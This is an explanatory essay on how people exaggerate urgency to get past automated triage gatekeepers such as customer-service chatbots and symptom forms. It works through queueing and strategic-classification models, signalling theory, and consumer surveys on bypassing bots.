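# Gaming Automated Triage: How People Perform Urgency to Reach a Human

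## How automated triage rations human attention

Automated triage uses software to rank or filter requests, and so to decide who gets a person's time and how soon. Companies use it for support lines, clinics for online symptom forms, and social media platforms for reports about posts. The software cannot directly observe how badly somebody needs help, so it relies on words, tone, form answers and the number of reports. People who work out what it responds to can supply more of that. Economists and computer scientists have good models of this behaviour, but good measurements of how often it happens are much scarcer.

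In 2025 John McGing called the US Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. According to KFF Health News, a chatbot gave canned answers to generic questions no matter what he said, and pressing keys did nothing. Eventually the bot "glitched or whatever", as McGing put it, and he reached an agent.

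The agency had introduced the bot that April. It asks callers "How can I help you today?" AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* explains that callers with a complicated problem can try to get past it by saying "agent". AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, called the line about 25 times to test it. When one tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot directed them to the website. It mentioned that some callers should say "agent" only after the tester repeated the question. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot disconnects some of her clients because it treats their question as answered.

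### From request to queue

In most automated triage, a request comes in as a call, a chat message, a form or a click on a "report" button, and software extracts signals from it, which can be anything the system can observe. Zendesk, a maker of help-desk software, documents a machine-learning model that reads the first message of a new support ticket and predicts its subject, its language and the writer's mood, with a confidence value for each. The mood scale has five steps, from Very Positive to Very Negative. Nearly everyone who writes to customer service has a problem, and Zendesk tuned the scale so that a message does not count as negative merely because an order has gone wrong. The mood rating therefore depends more on how the message is written.

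The system then turns the signals into a score and compares it with a threshold. A case above the threshold is escalated to a human. A case below it stays with the software, waits, or closes. Often the "score" is only a set of if-then rules, equivalent to a score of one or zero. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists such rules for Fin, its customer-service bot. Fin escalates immediately when a customer clearly asks for a human. If the customer shows signs of anger, Fin offers a human, though it may first try again to solve the problem. It also offers one when a customer types only "agent" or "support", or repeats themselves across three turns. Businesses can add their own rules, such as escalating when the software labels the customer's sentiment negative or when the order is worth more than a set amount. One sample instruction tells Fin to escalate immediately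 on words like "ridiculous" or "waste of time". A business can also choose to have conversations closed for some groups of customers and escalated for others.

Whatever does this sorting is commonly called a gatekeeper. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) applies the term to both bots and front-line employees, since both stand between the public and a more expensive expert. In its model of a human gatekeeper, the employee chooses after every failed attempt whether to try again, hand the customer over with an introduction, or send the customer to the next queue without one. The best choice depends on how many attempts have failed and how busy the employee and the expert are, so two identical requests can deserve different treatment at different hours. A software gatekeeper has fewer options and usually hands the customer over without an introduction.

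Evidence about gaming comes mainly from four settings. In customer service, a bot or phone menu screens customers before they reach a human agent, and detects both what they say and how they say it. On health forms, patients tick or type their symptoms, and software sorts the patients by urgency. Content platforms use reports from users, including the number of reports, to choose which posts a moderator reviews. The fourth setting is the inboxes where complaint offices receive consumer grievances and software projects receive security bug reports. An initial sort determines which of these messages get a specialist's time.

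### Why there is a threshold

Staff hours are the reason. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service in which a chatbot handles every request first, and whatever it fails to resolve joins a queue for one human agent. They have customer support in mind, but note that IT helpdesks and fraud screening have the same structure. The human can keep up only if work flows in no faster than it flows out. For each type of request k, write λₖ for its rate of arrival, pₖ for the chance that the bot resolves it at full effort, and μₖ for the rate at which the human finishes such cases. The condition is then

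Σ λₖ(1 − pₖ)/μₖ ≤ 1.

Suppose one request arrives each minute, all requests are of the same type, the bot resolves 80 percent, and each remaining case takes a person ten minutes. This creates 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of work per minute, twice what one person can do. With one person working, the backlog grows by about six cases an hour while the line is open. The organisation can hire a second person, improve the bot until it resolves 90 percent, or use a threshold to limit which cases reach a person.

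The Social Security phone line had this problem on a large scale. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The number of employees available for calls fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June, after which the agency assigned roughly 1,000 field-office workers a day to the line. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. Employees and automation together served 68 million callers, but about 25 million more calls ended without service. Some callers hung up, some missed their callback, some got a busy message, and some were still waiting for a callback at the end of the day, when the agency cancels those that remain.

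Waits have dropped sharply since. The Social Security Administration (2026) put its average speed of answer at 0.6 minutes in July 2026, and *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year, with call routing and voice recognition handling 40 percent of calls. The measure is generous to the agency, which at the time of the 2025 audit counted anyone who accepted a first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. Shorter waits for a human agent also don't help callers who can't get past the bot.

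Any threshold for escalation produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a case escalated to a person unnecessarily, and a missed case is one that needed a person but did not get one. In Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*, Declan Ivory, the company's head of customer support, describes both from the vendor's side. Escalating too readily gives staff work that the bot could easily have done, while escalating too rarely leaves the bot dealing with customers who are vulnerable or already angry.

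A hypothetical helpline gets 100 requests a day, 20 of which need a person. Its automated triage system gives each request a score from 0 to 10. The scores are informative but imprecise.

| Escalate at a score of | Cases escalated | Real need among them | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 or more | 20 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 40 | 18 | 22 | 2 |

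Lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 cuts missed cases from 12 to 7 but raises false alarms from 2 to 7. Lowering it to 4 would, in theory, leave only 2 missed cases.

Lowering the threshold helps only on paper, because staff still have to see the people it lets through. If they have time for 20 cases a day, a threshold of 8 leaves half their day idle and a threshold of 6 fills it exactly. A threshold of 4 sends them 40 cases, twice as many as they can see. If they take those cases in order of arrival, then on average 9 of the 20 people they reach will have a real need and 11 will not. Another 11 people who needed help will not be seen that day, compared with 7 at a threshold of 6. If staff instead start with the highest scores, they see the same 20 people as they would at a threshold of 6, so their fixed hours set the effective threshold, whatever number an administrator enters.

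The helpline can trade one error for the other only while it has places to spare. Once the day is full, the two errors rise together, because a place that goes to someone who did not need it is unavailable to someone who did. In this example 20 people need 20 places, so the two counts are always equal. A caller with a minor problem who talks their score up from 5 to 9 takes a place from someone near the cutoff, in the band from 6 to 7, where half the callers have a real need. With staffing fixed, the helpline can reduce both errors only by scoring need more accurately.

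### Need and signal

Need is how much a case would benefit from human attention. Nobody can read it directly from a message, and the signals in a message can overstate or understate it. A person can be furious about something trivial, or describe a serious problem in words that the gatekeeper does not detect.

*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, describes the second case in banking. It notes that with some chatbots "only specific words or syntax" may trigger the recognition of a dispute, which starts a bank's process for resolving it. A customer who writes that a charge makes no sense may be entitled to that process but never trigger it. Customers with limited English are at an even greater disadvantage. Much of the industry still used menus and keyword lists at the time. Newer bots depend less on exact phrases but still misread people.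 One of Dama's clients asked the Social Security bot, which runs on generative AI, about a disability overpayment and got information about a railroad retirement programme, although Dama also told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. Many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them say what is wrong, so their need is high and their signal is weak even if they don't understate the problem.

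### What counts as gaming

An automated gatekeeper receives only what people tell it, so it cannot distinguish those who exaggerate, those who understate their need, those who have learned to describe a real problem accurately, and those who simply ask for a human. A customer with a mild billing query may exaggerate by typing that the whole thing is ridiculous. A patient might leave a symptom off a form because reporting it would send them somewhere they do not want to go. A bank customer with a real problem may replace "this makes no sense" with "I dispute this charge", which is an accurate description of it.

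Gaming means changing the signal to get a better decision when the need has not changed. Exaggerating and minimising both count when people do them for that purpose. Saying "agent" to reach a person does not, because it truthfully states what the caller wants and makes no claim about urgency. Rewording a request to make it clearer is harder to classify, since it also changes the signal but not the need. It is not gaming, because the new words describe the need better.

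Cofone and Strandburg (2026), two legal scholars, include that exemption in their conditions for gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* lists four prerequisites for serious gaming when people are told how a decision system works. First, the system must rely on a proxy, a stand-in for what it aims to measure, that is loose enough to leave room for gaming. Second, people must be able to change the features in question. Third, the change must be worth the effort or expense. Fourth, the change must improve the proxy "without improving or better reflecting" the person's true eligibility. Wording and tone easily meet the first three conditions, since typing a harsher adjective takes little effort and no money. Changing the order total, which Intercom also accepts as a trigger, costs money.

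Computer scientists draw a similar line between gaming and improvement. A borrower who learns how a lender scores applications might fake an income, or might pay off a debt and become a better risk. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) formalizes the distinction and warns that it can be subtle, since an employer who rewards punctuality may or may not get more productive staff. The distinction fits triage awkwardly because improving would mean becoming needier, which no sensible system should encourage. The honest way to raise a triage score is therefore mostly to describe the problem better.

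People disagree about what counts as gaming when the gatekeeper works badly. A caller with a problem like McGing's, which the bot cannot handle, might feign fury and reach the agent they need within a minute. Cofone and Strandburg would not call this gaming. They reserve the word for strategic behaviour that gets people outcomes they do not merit, and they class getting round an unjustified refusal as "strategic error correction", which benefits society. Their view has considerable merit, because the caller corrected the gatekeeper's mistake. Organisations also have a motive to use the word loosely, since fear of gaming is one of their standard reasons for keeping decision rules secret.

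Callers who feign urgency are judging their own cases. Almost everyone stuck with a bot believes it has made a mistake, and some of them are wrong. Even a caller who is right takes a place in a full queue from someone whose need may be greater, and feigned anger makes anger a less reliable sign of need, no matter who feigns it. Defining gaming by the false signal is practical because the definition can be applied without first settling who deserved an agent. By this definition, a caller who feigns fury about a real problem is gaming the system, even though they should have had an agent from the start.

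## Why exaggeration pays: a model with numbers

Callers gain from faking anger when reaching a human is worth more to them than the effort of a convincing performance. Strategic classification, the study of decision rules for people who change their features in response, starts from that comparison. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard model. In its opening example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, and considers using the number of books to decide whom to admit. Books are cheap, so parents can buy ones that nobody will read, and the number becomes a poor predictor of how well a pupil will do.

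### The rule and the response

The model is a game with two moves. A designer announces a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person then decides whether to present different features, at a cost, and gets a verdict on whatever they present. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other moves and can predict how the other will respond.

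| Symbol | Meaning | On a helpline |
|---|---|---|
| X | the set of all possible features | every message a caller might send |
| D | how common each set of features is before anyone changes anything | the mix of honest messages |
| h(x) | the correct decision for a person with true features x: 1 to accept, −1 to reject | whether this caller should reach a human |
| f(x) | the decision under the announced rule, again 1 or −1 | whether the gatekeeper escalates |
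| c(x, y) | the cost of presenting features y when the true ones are x | the cost of faking |
| Δ(x) | the features that a person with true features x ends up presenting | the message the caller actually sends |

A person with true features x chooses the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible, and that choice is Δ(x). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Somebody who would otherwise face rejection therefore changes their features only if they can reach acceptable ones for less than 2, and they take the cheapest that will do. Somebody who already qualifies changes nothing. The designer, who knows all this, picks f to maximise

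Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))],

the probability that the decision on the features a person presents matches the correct decision on their true ones.

Acceptance is worth 2 only because of the values chosen for the labels. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies predictive models whose use changes what they predict, restates the game with labels of 0 and 1, so acceptance is worth 1. The rest of this section uses that scale.

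*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that cost rises in proportion to the size of the change. Under that assumption, the people who game the rule all start in a band just below the threshold, and they move exactly to the threshold. The width of the band is the gain divided by the cost per unit of change. People further down don't move because the cost would exceed the gain.

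This suggests what the designer should do: raise the threshold by the width of the band, so that only people who really qualify can afford to reach it. Hardt and colleagues show that a version of this works for what they call separable costs, where

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

Here c₂ depends on the features a person ends up with and c₁ on the ones they started with. Books fit the formula because going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs of this kind, the designer can learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples, and that rule is a threshold on c₂. With arbitrary costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming, although they had to assume what each change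 would cost a spammer.

Callers seldom know a gatekeeper's exact rule, and few calculate whether anger will help before they show it. The model describes how a well-informed, calculating person would respond to the incentive.

### A thousand people and 200 slots

Suppose 1,000 people contact a helpline in a day. Their needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and staff have 200 slots. Reaching a human is worth 1 to each caller, measured by how much effort the caller would put up with to get a slot. This value can be the same for everyone, even though some would benefit much more, because people with small problems dislike bots too. An honest message produces a signal equal to the caller's need. Inflating the signal takes 5 units of effort per unit of exaggeration, on the same scale as the value of a slot, so a caller with a need of 0.7 who wants to look like 0.8 spends 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

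Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, use the same payoffs to study public housing, procurement and research funding. People compete for a fixed number of items, each worth 1, and each person's payoff falls in proportion to how far they overstate their case.

If everyone is honest, the 200 people above a threshold of 0.8 are the 200 with the greatest need, and they fill the slots.

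When people respond to the rule, a slot worth 1 justifies inflating a signal by up to 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, so passing is worthwhile for everyone with a need above 0.6. As a result, 400 people claim 200 slots. The inflated signals are all 0.8, and the gatekeeper's pass-or-fail rule treats every claimant alike. If the gatekeeper then draws lots, half of the neediest 200 miss out on average.

Those 400 people have not allowed for one another. With a 50 percent chance of a slot, the claim is worth only 0.5, which pays for an inflation of 0.1, and anyone between 0.6 and 0.7 would have done better to stay quiet. If they do stay quiet, the odds improve and some of them are tempted back. To find where this settles, write t for the lowest need at which people still claim. There are then 1,000(1 − t) claimants, each with a chance of 0.2/(1 − t), and the person at t must just break even:

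0.2/(1 − t) = 5(0.8 − t).

The solution is t ≈ 0.676, so about 324 people claim urgency, each with a 62 percent chance of getting a slot. Roughly 124 slots go to the neediest 200 people and 76 to people who exaggerated. Competition discourages some exaggeration, but more than a third of the slots still go to people outside the neediest 200.

A designer who follows Hardt and colleagues raises the threshold by 0.2, to 1.0. A caller with a need of 0.79 would now lose 1.05 by exaggerating enough to get a slot worth 1, and gives up. Only people above 0.8 still gain by exaggerating, which restores exactly the right 200. But they all have to inflate their signals. Somebody with a need of 0.9 loses 0.5 by doing so, and somebody at 0.81 loses 0.95, almost the full value of the slot. Somebody at 0.95 who refuses to exaggerate gets no slot. The average inflation is 0.1 and the average loss is 0.5, so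 the 200 callers lose 100 between them, half the total value of their slots.

None of the other 800 callers spends anything. The neediest people spend to outbid rivals who end up making no false claims. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the field, finds the same pattern in the standard models: when signals sort people perfectly, everyone except the lowest type has to overspend to avoid being taken for a lower type.

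The higher threshold is perfect by the original model's measure, which counts only correct decisions. It gets all 200 slots right but wastes 100 units of effort, while the threshold of 0.8 gets 76 slots wrong and wastes about 38 units. Later researchers have been more concerned with the waste. Shen and colleagues judge their algorithms by how much manipulation they provoke as well as by how many mistakes they make. Li and Qiu let the planner put a weight on wasted effort, and recommend some randomness near the cutoff as a result.

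The helpline can also end up at 1.0 without anyone choosing it. Suppose staff take the highest scores first. A caller at 0.85 who stays honest can lose their place to a caller at 0.75 who inflates, so the caller at 0.85 inflates too. Scores climb to 1.0, where the inflation needed to keep up would cancel out the full value of a slot for the person at 0.8.

### As faking gets cheaper

A cost of 5 per unit is high for adding a few harsh adjectives. If the cost were lower, the designer could in principle keep raising the threshold. At a cost of 2.5, the band is 0.4 wide, the right threshold is 1.2, and the neediest 200 spend an average of 0.75 each. At a cost of 1, they spend 0.9. But most scales have a maximum, such as 10 for a pain score or Very Negative on Zendesk's mood scale.

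Suppose the helpline's scale ends at 1.0, so the threshold can't go any higher. If k is the cost per unit of exaggeration, the person at t breaks even when 0.2/(1 − t) = k(1 − t). The share of people who claim is then √(0.2/k), as long as k is between 0.2 and 5.

| Cost of faking, per unit | People who claim a slot | Chance for each | Slots that go to the neediest 200 | Total spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
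| 5 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 283 | 71% | 141 | 100 |
| 1 | 447 | 45% | 89 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 0 |

The total effort put into faking stays at 100 through most of the table because, as each unit of exaggeration takes less effort, more people exaggerate and they exaggerate more. The slots also go to less and less needy people. When the effort per unit falls to 0.2, everybody claims maximum urgency and the signal no longer shows who is needier, so the system becomes a lottery even though faking still takes some effort. Reducing the effort per unit from 0.2 to zero eliminates the wasted effort but doesn't change the lottery.

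### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can verify it. The theory goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). It is less bleak than the bottom row of the table, because cheap talk can carry information when the two sides want roughly the same thing.

In a simple model, a nurse decides how long each appointment should be. The right length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and every patient wants 6 minutes more than that. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual length and the one it prefers. Patients can't credibly name an exact figure, because they would add 6 minutes if the nurse took it at face value and 12 if she subtracted 6. They can credibly send a cruder message, in which those who should get under 18 minutes say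 "short" and the rest say "long". The nurse responds with the average for each group, 9 minutes or 39. A patient who should get 18 minutes would like 24, which is 15 minutes from either answer, so they gain nothing by switching. Everyone else strictly prefers the answer meant for them. With a bias of 6 minutes, at most two distinct messages can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in such a setting always takes this form, with the sender revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

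The nurse learns something from her patients because they don't want appointments of unlimited length, but most callers who face a bot want a human, whatever their problem. As Sobel's survey explains, if every type of sender prefers the same response, they will all send whichever message produces it, and the receiver might as well ignore the message. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In the 20 percent lottery, for example, all 1,000 callers say "urgent," so the gatekeeper learns nothing from the word.

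In real queues, some callers prefer the bot. If reaching a human takes forty minutes on hold, a caller who only wants the opening hours would rather ask the bot, so the gatekeeper can take "quick question" at face value. This makes claims of low need more believable than claims of high need, at least where the software is good at simple requests.

### When a signal still separates people

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic account of signals that work because they are hard to produce. An employer can observe people's education but not their ability. If able people find education easier, they can get enough of it that less able people won't bother to copy them. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if education teaches nothing useful.

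The requirement behind this is the single-crossing condition. In terms of triage, take a weaker signal with a worse outcome and a stronger signal with a better one. If a caller finds the stronger signal at least worth its extra cost, then every caller with greater need must strictly prefer it. With only two groups, the needy (N) and the others (O), the arithmetic is short. Write v for what a human is worth to each group and c for what the strong signal costs them. The signal separates the groups when

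c_N < v_N and c_O > v_O.

Suppose a bank escalates disputes only when the customer gives the date, the amount and the merchant, and reaching a human is worth 1 to every customer. A customer with a real dispute can copy these details from a statement, a burden of perhaps 0.1. A customer without one has to invent a transaction and risk being caught, which might be a burden of 1.5. Only the customer with a real dispute will send the details. Typing "ridiculous" takes almost no effort, so both will type it.

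A signal that is equally burdensome for everyone can still separate people if the needy value the result more. Sobel makes this point about firms that "burn money" on advertising. If a half-hour hold is a burden of 0.5 for every caller, it would put off those to whom reaching a human is worth 0.3 and keep those to whom it is worth 0.9. But the burden is often heavier for people in greater need. An hour on hold is harder on somebody in pain than on somebody who is bored, so the people who give up may be the ones the helpline most wants to keep.

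Most lies are possible but have some downside for the liar, who may risk a penalty, have to work at a forgery, or just dislike lying. Kartik (2008) models such lies in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates. Receivers expect this and discount the claims, so a person who tells the plain truth looks less needy than they are. People therefore exaggerate just to avoid being underestimated. Receivers can still infer the true need of senders lower on the scale, because each inflates by a predictable amount, but senders near the top have little room left to exaggerate and cluster on the strongest messages.

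That is a problem for triage, where the gatekeeper most needs to tell the high cases apart. A form that can distinguish a mild headache from a moderate one, but gives a migraine and a stroke the same maximum score, doesn't do what triage most requires. Kartik finds that the crowding shrinks as people lose more by lying, and that they come close to telling the truth when they would lose a great deal. When they would lose very little, many cases crowd together and the language becomes extremely inflated, much as in the lower rows of the table.

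### Skill at faking

Everyone in the example so far has faked at the same price. Without that assumption, even a well-chosen threshold lets the wrong people in.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 callers, at every level of need, are good at sounding urgent and lose 5 per unit of exaggeration, as before. The other half find it difficult or distasteful and lose 25. For a slot worth 1, fluent callers will exaggerate by up to 0.2 and awkward callers by only up to 0.04. The threshold that fills exactly 200 slots is now 0.92. Fluent callers pass if their need is above 0.72, which admits 140 of them, and awkward callers pass only if theirs is above 0.88, which admits 60. Forty fluent callers with needs between 0.72 and 0.80 displace 40 awkward callers with needs between 0.80 and 0.88. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because it moves both cutoffs by the same amount.

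If the value of a slot doubles to 2, perhaps because the bot has got worse, both groups can exaggerate twice as much. If the scale allows scores above 1.0, the threshold that fills 200 slots is 1.04. It admits 180 fluent callers, with needs as low as 0.64, and only 20 awkward ones, all with needs above 0.96. The number of misplaced slots rises from 40 to 80.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that this holds under fairly general conditions. In the model, people differ in their "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The paper's applications are credit scores, school tests and web search, but the argument also applies to any triage system in which the honest signal is a fair guide to need.

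A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), gives a version simple enough to calculate with:

x = η + mβγ.

In the model, x is the observed signal and η is the natural action, which here stands for need. Gaming ability, γ, covers how easily a person can manipulate the signal and how willing they are to do so. The decision puts weight β on the signal, and m measures how easy the signal is to manipulate in general. If need and gaming ability are unrelated and have equal variance, need accounts for 1/(1 + (mβ)²) of the variance in the signal. That is 80 percent when mβ is 0.5, half when it is 1, and 20 percent when it is 2.

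The single-crossing condition fails here because the score combines how serious the problem is with how the person presents it. A score of 0.92 might come from a calm person in serious trouble or a practised complainer with a moderate problem, and the two can't be distinguished by the score alone.

Stakes in triage often rise, because a slot is worth more when the bot resolves little and the queue is long. The signal is therefore likely to be least reliable on the days when slots are scarcest. Frankel and Kartik also find that letting more observers see people's actions can leave existing observers less informed. If a company began using its anger score for refunds as well as escalation, customers would have another reason to raise the score, which could make it less informative for the people who handle escalations.

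### What each exaggerator costs the others

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the rule accepts everyone who passes, so one person's gaming takes nothing from anyone else. A helpline with 200 slots can't accept everyone when more than 200 people claim. At the threshold of 0.8, 324 people claim and each has a 62 percent chance of getting a slot. One more claimant lowers everyone's chance from 200/324 to 200/325, a drop of about a fifth of a percentage point that no one will notice. Added up over the 324 people, the loss is 0.615 of a slot, which is exactly the newcomer's own chance of getting one. The newcomer's gain therefore comes entirely from the other claimants, and whatever the newcomer put into exaggerating is an additional loss.

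*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds such harms to the standard model. A person's payoff becomes the gain from a good decision, minus the cost of changing their features, minus the harm, T, that other people's manipulation does to them. In the school example, a rush of parents drives up the price of books. If many applicants claim to be top of the same class, the university starts to audit them all. If any two people harm each other equally, and certain other conditions hold, the model has a single stable outcome that a computer can find efficiently.

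Hossain and colleagues' model fits a queue with fixed slots only loosely. In their model, the decision about each person still depends only on that person's features, and T is an extra burden, whereas in a queue other people's claims change the decision itself. Li and Qiu's model is closer because its number of items is fixed from the start.

In this example, exaggeration leaves four callers in five better off. When honest triage at 0.8 is replaced by the free-for-all in which faking costs nothing, the 200 neediest callers go from a certain slot to a 20 percent chance and lose 0.8 each, or 160 in total. The other 800 go from no chance to a 20 percent chance and gain 0.2 each, which is also 160. By the callers' own valuations, the collapse of honest triage is a pure transfer from the neediest callers to the rest.

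The loss shows up when we add up the need of the people who get slots. Honest triage gives 200 slots to people with an average need of 0.9, for a total of 180. The lottery gives them to people with an average need of 0.5, for a total of 100. A caller who expected big problems on some days and small ones on others, and who cared about getting help when it mattered, would choose the honest system in advance. But on any day with a small problem, the same caller would still do better by exaggerating.

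## How people find out what the gatekeeper responds to, and whether secrecy stops them

The callers in the last section knew the helpline's threshold exactly. Real callers know much less at first, and many organisations keep their rules secret to stop them from learning more. People still have several ways to find out, and in some models a secret rule leads to more mistakes than a published one.

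### Ways of finding out

The simplest method is trial and error. A patient can fill in an online symptom form, change one answer, submit it again and compare the results. If the outcome depends on a single score from 0 to 100, seven attempts are enough to find the cutoff, because each halves the range it could be in. This works only if the software is consistent and doesn't recognise repeat visitors. Phone menus take longer to test, but a caller who reached an agent last month by staying silent will probably stay silent again.

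People also pool what they learn. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) reviews studies of Uber drivers, who work out the rules of the dispatch software from clues and tests. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm.

Some of the rules are already public. Intercom's help pages list the default triggers for its bot, including anger and repetition, and AARP told its readers to say "agent". Employees who know which words move a ticket up the queue can also tell their friends, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The newest method is to ask a chatbot how to word a request so that a company takes it seriously.

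### What two surveys found

Two surveys suggest that looking for ways round automation is common. ServiceNow, which sells customer service software, commissioned one of them, the *Consumer Voice Report* (2024), from the polling company Opinium. It covers 2,000 UK consumers. According to ServiceNow's announcement, as printed in PCR's *Majority of UK consumers ‘hacking’ customer service to avoid automated chatbots* (2024), 77 percent look up tips and "hacks" online to avoid a chatbot, 73 percent ask friends and family, 75 percent press no menu options in the hope of reaching a person, and 49 percent have posted advice of their own.

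The last figure looks high, since it would mean that about half of British adults have published tips on avoiding bots. The announcement paraphrases the survey questions, so it is unclear whether people had done these things once or do them habitually. ITPro's *So you introduced an AI chatbot for customers* reported that three-quarters "regularly" press no buttons, but the announcement doesn't use that word. ServiceNow (2024) dates the fieldwork to January 2025, nine months after it published the results, presumably a misprint for January 2024.

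The other survey comes from Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm Propeller Insights questioned 1,001 US adults who had dealt with a customer service department in the previous year, and did not weight the results. In Parloa's press release, *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands* (2026), 53.6 percent admitted to bypassing a chatbot or phone menu to force a transfer. Of those, it reports, 43.9 percent tried yelling "human" or "person", 34.8 percent repeatedly pressed zero and random digits, and 17 percent swore. Asking politely was the most common approach.

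If "of those" is accurate, the shares of all respondents are much smaller than the published figures. But the index describes its results as percentages of respondents, so the phrase may be a mistake in the press release.

| Tactic | Share of all respondents, if "of those" is right | Share of all respondents, if the figures already cover everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Yelled "human" or "person" | 24% | 44% |
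| Pressed zero and random digits | 19% | 35% |
| Swore | 9% | 17% |

The index also reports that 61.2 percent of consumers yell at automation to reach a human faster, more than the 53.6 percent who admitted to circumventing it at all. Perhaps some people don't count yelling as circumvention. Tangermann (2026) reports the survey in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, under a line saying that "most Americans" yell "human" or "person", which is wrong on either reading of the 43.9 percent figure.

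Most of these tactics, like saying "agent", aren't gaming, and someone who swears at a bot may just be angry. Both surveys count only attempts, so they can't show whether shouting or swearing gets anyone through. Both sponsors also sell products they market as a fix for bad automation, which gives them a reason to publicise how much people dislike current systems.

### When a hidden rule does worse than an open one

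Secrecy stops being a good defence when people guess at the rule. If people who didn't know the rule told the truth instead, the helpline could keep its threshold at 0.8. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that information about a rule may leak and that outsiders can often learn the rule from the decisions it produces.

Ghalme and colleagues study an organisation that is aware of gaming and sets its rule accordingly, as the helpline did when it raised its threshold to 1.0, but then keeps the rule secret. People form their own estimate of it from decisions they have seen. Write f for the true rule, f̂ for the rule people believe in, and err for the share of people who get the wrong decision. The price of opacity is

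err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

or the error rate when people respond to their guess, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

A small error in guessing the threshold can have a large effect. Suppose every caller believes that the helpline's threshold is 0.97 when it is really 1.0. Only 30 of the 1,000 callers have a need between those two figures, but all 200 of the neediest callers fail, because callers exaggerate only as much as they think necessary. Those with needs between 0.77 and 0.97 present a signal of 0.97, the few above that stay honest, and practically nobody reaches 1.0. The price of opacity is therefore 20 percentage points. Guessing too high does less damage. If callers believe the threshold is 1.03, and the scale goes that far, the 30 callers with needs between 0.80 and 0.83 give up because passing seems to take more exaggeration than a slot is worth. The other 170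 of the neediest callers pass, after exaggerating more than they had to.

In the model, everyone whose outcome changes because of secrecy would have passed under the open rule and now fails. Some of them were exaggerators who didn't deserve to pass, so failing them corrects mistakes, but secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes. All the other changes are new mistakes. If E is the share of people whose outcome changes and err(f, f) is the share the open rule gets wrong, the price of opacity is therefore at least E − 2 err(f, f). It must be positive when secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. When the open rule is poor, the price can be negative, which means secrecy reduces errors.

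Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the decision rule on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, with simulated borrowers who adjusted features such as available credit. When each borrower had seen only a few past decisions, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, far more than any real borrower could study, it still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

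A wrong guess does less harm at a helpline with a fixed number of slots than at a lender with a fixed cutoff. If nobody reaches 1.0, staff will take the callers with the highest signals. In the example with a guess of 0.97, about 26 slots would go to the wrong callers, instead of 200 needy callers going without one. The result also depends on the organisation not knowing what people guess. If it could predict that, it could adjust the rule accordingly.

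### Rules that change

Operators revise a gatekeeper's rule as they find mistakes, and people who can't see the current version may keep responding to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who know only the past rules, as university applicants know last year's cutoff scores. Each person responds to a weighted average of those rules, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the longer people remember. Hiding the current rule can multiply the gatekeeper's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or in other circumstances by a number called k_in.

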